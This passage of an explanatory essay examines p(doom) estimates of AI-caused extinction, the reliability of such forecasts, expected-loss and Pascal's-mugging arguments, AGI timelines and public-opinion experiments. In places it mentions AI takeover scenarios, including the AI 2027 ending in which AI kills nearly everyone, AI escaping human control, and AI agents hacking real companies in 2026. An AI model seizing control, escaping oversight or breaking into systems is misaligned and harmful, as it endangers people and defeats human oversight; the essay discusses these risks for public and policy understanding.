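If all four premises are true, society should take the affordable action. Critics have disputed all four, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still reject the argument because of the third or fourth. But most of the public debate is about p. People call their own estimate their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published estimates range from well below 1% to 80%.

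### Where the percentages come from

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the best exercise of its kind but think nobody should base policy on its results. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

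The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger number of AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very high answers. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

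Only about 10% of the researchers invited responded, and those at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, which is a long time in this field.

The figure that reached the widest audience was the personal estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger responded that people at Anthropic sincerely believed AI could kill everyone. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he added, in a post quoted by Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*.

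Others gave higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70%. In a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors gave 60–80%. Other respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and some said that nobody knew enough to give a number.

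| Who | What would happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger | Death of all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Irving | Human extinction | No date given | About 50% |
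| Williams | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Three Nordic mathematicians | Extinction or similar loss of control | 2050 | 60–80% |

Most rows of this table answer different questions. A researcher who expects people to live comfortably but powerlessly under machine rule could answer the AI Impacts survey with a high number and Hubinger's question with a low one. Estimates also depend on the size of the disaster. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites estimates of 0.38% for extinction this century and 2.1% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population.

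A forecast's deadline is easily lost when the forecast is repeated. The same Irish Times article attributes a forecast of more than 10% by 2030 to an Anthropic "whistleblower", which looks like a garbled version of Hubinger's. If the yearly chance were constant, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while 10% over four years would be about 2.6%.

The choice of respondents can also change the average estimate a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard talk on the subject gave an average answer of about 50% before it started. The organisers had taken the question, with slight changes in wording, from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers' mean answer was 16.2%. People who think AI may kill everyone are presumably more likely to attend such a talk.

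*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question. I would not count these answers as independent evidence, since the models learned from text written by people, probably including earlier surveys.

Two forecasters with the same beliefs may report different figures. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Your probability of catastrophe is the average, about 5%, but you could also truthfully say there is an even chance that the risk is only 0.1%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, prefers the second kind of statement. He calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. But you need the average to calculate expected loss.

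### No past cases and no tested model

Every p(doom) is a degree of belief, like the confidence Kaplan and Garrick describe in drawing a numbered coupon. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that the theory behind such probabilities requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, so those beliefs can still be very wrong about the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask what could persuade a sceptic to accept one of these numbers. One possibility is to count how often an event happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, can count accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. For AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will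 build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

A trustworthy model could replace the count. For asteroids, astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, and there is no comparable model of either.

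Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a forecaster's track record reveals little about skill with rare events. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore put one-in-a-million dangers at 1% throughout a long career without anyone detecting the error from the scores.

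They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They choose not to weigh the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a defensible view about law, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the probability.

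Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote in a preface that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They are warning the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers, who may assume that a percentage comes from a validated method because most published forecasts do. They don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and Narayanan himself advises a forecasting panel on AI.

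#### The forecasters' replies

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, replied to the original essay with *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. One of its arguments is that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. For example, calling the risk "negligible" is also a claim about probability.

The manager also argues that people can use numbers to work out how they should respond to news. In one example, a sceptic puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the worried person 80%, so the sceptic's estimate of the extinction risk rises to one in 1,000, while the worried person's rises only to 10.2%.

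This example shows why it helps to state risks as numbers, partly because it contains a mistake that nobody could have caught if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely". If there is a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the sceptic's estimate to 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone contributes 1 in 100,000 to the current estimate, which is ten times the sceptic's starting figure of 1 in a million. The sceptic should have started with a higher estimate or planned to raise it less after an attack.

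The manager's real example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The rising forecasts were informative, but this is only one success, and wars have far more precedent than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can do well on geopolitics and AI milestones, but they question whether that skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

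One way to narrow that gap is to forecast smaller disasters as well. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, in which AI systems estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters of increasing size. These range from a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The forecasts for smaller disasters will be tested first. So far, the forecasts for the largest are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A good record on accidents that kill a thousand people would be some evidence of skill at forecasting larger ones, but it might reveal little about skill at forecasting whether an AI will deliberately take control.

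Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a method for telling whether 1% or 10% is the better estimate. But that doesn't mean the chance is low, and the same lack of evidence undermines anyone who is sure it is one in a million. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, and there seems to be little more anyone can say in favor of the figure.

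Some people conclude that we should argue without probabilities. An article in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, recommends a "maximin" approach to AI, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, however likely that outcome is. But the same reasoning applies to any disaster anyone can imagine, so we still need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is to decide which to take seriously. Lohn (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but wants analysts to use other ways of describing uncertainty alongside them.

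### How large the loss would be

Few people would deny that human extinction is an enormous loss, so the second premise causes trouble mainly when a speaker takes the probability from one kind of event and the loss from another. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at MIT. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs. A reader who sees only the headline might easily imagine something much worse.

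If we keep to extinction and count only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss depends heavily on whose estimate we use.

| Estimate | Expected deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 30 million | 0.4 million |
| AI experts: 3% by 2100 | 240 million | 3 million |
| Hubinger: 10% within ten years | 800 million | 80 million |

The argument depends heavily on p. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. By expected loss, extinction from AI deserves about a third as much priority as road safety if we use the superforecasters' figure for p, and nearly 70 times as much if we use Hubinger's.

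Some people also count everyone who might ever live if humanity survives as part of the loss, which could be trillions of people or more. The expected loss is then so large on any of these estimates that p hardly matters. That should make a listener suspicious, because the argument would still work if p were one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God however unlikely it is that he exists, because the reward for being right is infinite.

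### Pascal's mugging

The third premise, that priority should follow expected loss, has odd consequences when there is no limit on how large a loss someone can claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue between Pascal and an unarmed mugger.

Suppose a stranger promises to use magic powers to save a thousand lives if you give him $10. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, so the expected benefit of paying him is a billionth of a life, and you keep your money. He then raises his promise to a thousand trillion lives. If your probability stays the same, the expected benefit is now a thousand lives, and paying him looks like a far better use of $10 than giving it to any ordinary charity.

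Larger promises are surely less believable, but this answers him only if your doubt grows at least as fast as his promise, and he can name a number a trillion times larger in a few seconds. Most people think anyone who pays has made a mistake, though philosophers disagree about what the mistake is.

Bradley Monton's 2019 paper *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* defends a simple solution, which is that people may ignore any possibility whose probability is below some cutoff, however good or bad it would be. Monton thought the right cutoff could vary from person to person, and put his own at roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon had suggested a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. He took that to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, a risk such men don't worry about.

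A cutoff does defeat the mugger's argument, but whether a risk falls below the cutoff depends on how we group the possibilities. Suppose your cutoff is one in a million and an engineer says that a reactor has a 10% chance of exploding. She then lists 200,000 separate ways it could happen, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million. If you apply the cutoff to each item, you ignore all of them, and so ignore a 10% chance of an explosion.

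You could apply the cutoff to the total chance instead, but someone has to decide which risks to include. All the ways this reactor could explode seem to belong together, but it is less clear whether to add explosions at other reactors, or the chance over the next 50 years. A yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 is below Buffon's cutoff, but the chance over 50 years is about 1 in 400, well above it. Homeowners who ignore each hazard separately have the same problem on a smaller scale.

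#### Whether 1% or 10% is a mugging

People who worry about AI often reply that they aren't asking anyone to act on a tiny probability. This reply is good but incomplete. A 1% chance is 100 times Buffon's cutoff and trillions of times Monton's, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far above both. Homeowners buy flood insurance against a 1% chance, and people generally consider that reasonable.

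You can seriously doubt the people who say 10% and still end up with a probability in this range. If you think there is a 1 in 10 chance that they are roughly right, and no risk otherwise, your own probability is 1%. To get below Buffon's cutoff, you would need to be more than 99.9% sure that they are wrong.

But this calculation would be unsound if it worked for every claim. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine that the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Hardly anyone would give them a 1 in 10 chance of being right. A number alone is no reason to believe a claim, whoever states it, so only the evidence and arguments behind the number can make the case of AI different. The reply to Pascal's mugging therefore succeeds only if the first premise already has some independent support. I think it has enough to rule out a probability as low as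 one in a quadrillion, but whether it has enough to support 10% is the same question as before.

The reply also concerns the probability of the catastrophe, while a person deciding what to do may care about the probability of preventing it. Suppose a national programme would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.9%, which gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If 100 million taxpayers share the cost, each one's contribution has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of doing so. Taxpayers who each ignored chances below one in a billion would all refuse to contribute, although the programme would save 8 million lives on average. This is the grouping problem again, and here it is sensible to judge the programme as a whole. Someone deciding whether to give up her career to work on AI safety has a harder decision, because her own chance of preventing a catastrophe may really be minute.

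### What it would cost to lower the risk

A huge expected loss is no reason to act if nothing can be done about it. The fourth premise therefore compares the probability with and without some measure. If p₀ is the probability without it, p₁ the probability with it, L the loss and C the cost, the measure is worthwhile on average when:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying advanced AI by a year would cause a million deaths by postponing new medicines. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, the delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by 1 million divided by the world population of 8 billion, or 0.0125 percentage points. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the delay needs to remove only 1/800 of it. If the risk is 0.38%, the delay needs to remove about 1/30 of it. If the risk is 0.01%, even removing all of it wouldn't be enough.

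Critics think delay would do a lot of harm. WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes the "effective accelerationists", who expect AI to advance medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work, and therefore think every restriction delays these benefits. Others in the American technology industry worry that regulation would let China overtake the United States. If that happened and the Chinese developers were less careful, p₁ could be higher than p₀, and the measure would have made things worse.

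Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compare restrictions on AI with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think rival states can match the best systems within months. Restrictions would also deny useful tools to everyone to stop a few criminals. They would rather spend money on resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when someone misuses AI.

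Their case for resilience depends on their views that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it suitable goals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes both views in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. If the group is right, resilience might not be enough.

Another drawback is political. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that putting AI under tight central control could lead to totalitarianism. He says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself posed a material risk of extinction, so his objection to the fourth premise depends partly on his view of the first.

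Many critics worry more about wrong priorities than about delay. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction warnings sincere but mistaken, and harmful to AI safety. They note that when AI agents hacked real companies in the summer of 2026, the news received far less attention than Coxon's resignation. They also mention a 2019 report's estimate that most countries could prepare properly for pandemics for $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments mostly had not done so when COVID-19 arrived a year later.

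The hacking example shows that extinction attracts more coverage, but not that this coverage came at the expense of other topics. Coxon's resignation may well have led people to read about the hacks for the first time. In the AI Impacts survey, at least, researchers reported concern about both extinction and nearer harms. Portfolio reports that 83% were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, and half gave the worst outcomes a chance of 10% or more. Public attention and government budgets are limited, so warnings about one danger could still crowd out another, but the critics haven't measured how often this happens.

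There is a little evidence that affordable measures exist. When the MIT panel took cost-effective precautions into account, its estimates for all 24 risks fell, according to IDM, though five stayed above 10%. These are experts' judgements about precautions nobody has tried, so they have the same weakness as p(doom).

People who agree about the risk can also disagree about the remedy. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of AI researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys used different questions, so this may not mean that many people have changed their minds.

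The fourth premise is easiest to defend for measures that would be worth having anyway, such as better computer security and preparation for pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor support this kind of policy because it helps even if the risk of extinction is negligible. The premise is hardest to defend for a long halt to AI development, because the downsides could be very large and both sides are guessing about the benefit.

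### The 2023 statement and a bare percentage

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability, unlike Hubinger's message three years later, which contained little besides a probability.

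| Premise | The 2023 statement | "More than 10% within the next decade" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | High enough to matter, with no figure or date | More than 1 in 10 by about 2036 |
| Loss | Human extinction | The death of all humans |
| Priority | A global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Left to the listener |
| Remedy | Something can reduce the risk, but the statement doesn't name it | Left to the listener |

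The 2023 statement relies on the authority of its signatories to persuade readers. Someone who thought the chance was 1% could sign it alongside someone who thought it was 50%, which helps explain how it attracted so many names. But readers can't tell how worried the signatories are, much as Sherman Kent's colleagues could agree on "serious possibility" without agreeing about the odds. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also left the odds unclear in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

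Listeners can accept a percentage without accepting any policy, but they have to trust one speaker's judgement to distinguish 10% from 1%. Some will also wonder why he works for a company that builds the technology. The estimate does give them a definite claim with a deadline, though it would be easier to test if he had also named developments that would change it.

A number also doesn't settle how alarmed people should be. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at 15% and described herself as a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such numbers are mostly guesswork, would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They strongly disagree with the 2023 statement but praise it for making its claim bluntly, without presenting it as a measurement.

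Someone who wants the public to act on a 10% estimate still has to say what should be done, what the downsides would be and how much it would reduce the risk. Of the people quoted here, Williams came closest. His 70% estimate applied only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so listeners could at least tell what he thought would help. To judge whether those measures were worth their downsides, they would also need his estimate of the risk with the measures in place.

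## Telling the public that transformative AI may be a few years away

People who warn about AI often give a date as well as a probability of catastrophe, and listeners can easily misunderstand the date too. A timeline, or forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, should give a probability for each date, such as a 10% chance by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2034. The later date is the median, meaning the forecaster thinks transformative AI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. News reports often give a single year, and people may remember it as the year someone said AI would arrive.

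### Forecasts that move

If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, anyone who heard "AI by 2028" will think the forecaster was wrong, although she gave this outcome a 90% chance. Her probability of arrival by 2034 should fall only slightly, from 50% to about 44%. That is the 40% she originally put on the years from 2029 to 2034, divided by the 90% chance she gave to no arrival by the end of 2028 (0.40 / 0.90). The table completes her forecast with a few more invented figures.

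| Transformative AI arrives by the end of | Forecast today | Forecast if nothing arrives by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 0% |
| 2034 | 50% | 44% |
| 2036 | 55% | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% | 72% |
| Ever | 90% | 89% |

Her median has moved from 2034 to 2036, though all she has learned is that transformative AI didn't arrive in years when she thought it probably wouldn't. Without other news, the median forecast for any event gets later as time passes and the event doesn't happen. In practice she would also have watched progress in AI research, which could move her forecast much further in either direction.

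In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has systems far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo's own median forecast at the time was 2028, and some of his co-authors had later ones. These forecasts are consistent with a scenario set in 2027, because 2027 could be the most likely single year even if most of the probability fell in later years.

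By November 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The Guardian reported the change in January 2026 under a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, which made a revised forecast sound like a change of plan. In April 2026 he and his colleagues moved their dates earlier.

A two-year change in a median can reflect a small change of mind. Someone who gave a 50% chance by 2028 and 60% by 2030 could lower both figures by ten points, and her median would move to 2030. She would still see a 40% chance by 2028, which is little reason for reassurance. But the scenario's authors made this misunderstanding more likely by putting a year in the title. A story has to be set in some year, but readers can easily mistake a year in a title for a prediction, especially when that year is earlier than the authors'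 own medians.

### Current forecasts

Forecasts still differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 survey in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. A headline saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would omit this condition. A forecaster who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of this happening by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%.

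On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system is much earlier. In December 2023 it was August 2032, according to Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. It later dropped to 2031, but by July 2026 it was October 2032, close to the 2023 forecast but about six years away instead of nearly nine.

Forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Metaculus uses a short list of specific tests. Wording can matter even when the same people answer. *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) gives an example from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. When the question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers' combined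 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. When it was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. It is hard to see why automating the last job should take 69 years longer than automating the last task, so at least one of the dates must depend more on how the question was worded than on what researchers expect from AI.

### The dates that the public expects

Many Americans expected advanced AI soon even before chatbots became popular. GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, reported that the US public put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years at 54%. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, the median American expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. But the survey did not define these terms, so someone who had just tried ChatGPT might reasonably have thought it was almost general already, and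 nobody can check whether the two-year forecast came true.

Swedes looked far more sceptical a year later. Between June and October 2024, Fors Connolly and colleagues asked 1,026 adults whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
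| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| AI that does all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

The "never" column probably exaggerates people's certainty. Respondents could say only that a development would happen or that it wouldn't, so someone who thought human-level AI had a 30% chance would probably have chosen "will not" and been counted in the 72% along with people who think the idea is absurd.

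More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to match humans at every job. These answers may be consistent, since a machine could conceivably escape human control without being able to do every job, such as repairing roofs. The question about jobs also resembled the one that led AI researchers to forecast 2116, as Fors Connolly and colleagues point out. Only a quarter of the people they invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

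People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, though the correlation was weak (0.14). Education made no detectable difference to the dates people gave. These results give little reason to think that Swedes would expect superintelligence sooner if they knew more about AI.

The public and forecasters diverged when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question about software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026, AI could complete tasks that take an expert about 1.5 hours, with 80% success.

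| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 (median) | Year in which AI manages 8-hour tasks (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

All three groups expected the length to roughly double within the year. After that, the public's answers imply that going from 3 hours to 8 will take another decade, or about seven years per doubling. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling in little more than a year. These medians come from separate questions, so few individuals may have held exactly this combination of views. Still, the public seems to agree with the forecasters about the next few months but expect progress to slow abruptly afterwards.

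### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people become more concerned when told that transformative AI will arrive sooner. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted transformative AI, described as advances in machine learning and robotics that could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted arrival year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, the control, received no timeline.

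Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated how worried they were about losing their jobs and how much they supported policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read about AI, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no more support for policies to address it. Participants' estimates of when job losses would occur also hardly changed.

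*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's news article about the study, first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, then that only the 2060 text significantly raised their worry. The study's abstract contradicts the first claim and is compatible with the second. Reading about AI and jobs seems to have raised concern somewhat, but bringing the date closer didn't raise it further.

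The experiment does not show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 6 points and the 2026 text by 4. Only the first result would be statistically significant, but the 2-point difference between them could easily be chance. For the same reason, the experiment could have missed a small effect of nearer dates.

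The 2060 result is also odd because many participants had little reason to fear for their own jobs that far ahead. Someone aged 45 in 2024 would be 81 by then. Participants may have been thinking of their children, or perhaps reading anything about automation reminds people that their jobs are insecure.

The lack of any effect on policy is less surprising. In three earlier experiments, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), Zhang found that raising awareness of workplace automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. A person can expect to lose her job to AI, and worry about it, without changing her view on policy, because she thinks that retraining is useless or that a basic income would cost too much.

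### Distance or disbelief

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about things more abstractly the more distant they seem. Distance can mean time, space, social difference or improbability. If you plan to move house in five years, you may think of a fresh start, but if you are moving next week, you think about boxes and a van. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that someone who reads "2060" will picture a changed economy, while someone who reads "2026" will picture her own desk and manager. The nearer date should therefore feel more threatening.

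It didn't, and a later test found little support for the theory itself. In *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, with a separate experiment for each kind of distance. Making an event less likely had almost no effect on how abstractly people thought about it (0.03 standard deviations). Social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly, the opposite of the prediction, but that effect disappeared once they corrected for a flaw in the answer options. They conclude that the evidence for the theory's predictions is limited and call the results a "critical challenge" to it.

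These experiments measured abstraction, so people might still worry more about near events for other reasons. The simplest explanation of Menon and Zhang's result is that participants didn't believe the near dates. Suppose a reader gives the 2026 forecast a 10% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 50% chance. Even if losing her job in 2026 would trouble her three times as much as losing it in 2060, the 2026 text gives her less to worry about (0.1 × 3 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5). Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible, but acknowledged that their design didn't test this. They could have tested it by asking participants how likely they thought the forecast was.

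People had good reason to doubt the 2026 date, because the year is nearly over and AI hasn't replaced most software engineers, clerks, teachers or nurses. The texts also presented a single year as the expert forecast, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a forecast such as a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2035.

Predictions that transformative AI is a few years away may be easier to believe now than they were in March 2024. The best AI systems could then reliably complete only software tasks that take a person a few minutes. By spring 2026, they could reliably complete tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours. AI agents have also broken into real companies' computer systems. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than a third of American workers were using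 generative AI at the end of 2025. On average, workers thought they had a 20% chance of losing their jobs to it within two years, whether or not they used it at work.

In a UK study reported in Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, nearly six in ten people agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. This may overstate how many people expect that to happen, because people tend to agree with survey statements, and someone who thought the chance was 5% could truthfully agree that AI "could" do this.

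Repeating the experiment today might well find that nearer dates cause more worry if disbelief was the main reason for the 2024 result, but it should find much the same result if people don't respond to dates for some other reason. Policy support might stay flat either way. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI hasn't become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies, although people widely expect it to transform the labour market.

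### Other messages about AI

Other experiments have also changed how worried people are about AI, and some have reduced their worry. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. When the researchers gave a random group scientific information about the likely effects on jobs, that group's concern fell. The response depended on what people already believed about the future of work, so the same message may calm some readers but not others.

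Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the complaint that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. They studied more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms, such as bias and disinformation, or its benefits. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that people were more concerned about immediate harms than about future threats to humanity. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

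This is good evidence that one kind of worry doesn't automatically drive out the other in a reader's mind. Extinction stories could still crowd out other dangers in newspapers and parliaments, but testing that would require studying what editors print and what legislators debate.

#### An hour's argument at Harvard

Most experiments use a few headlines or a short text. The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard much more. Before the talk, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50% on average. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

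About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, to 57%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but that was a move of only one step among the seven ranges people could choose from. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
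|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
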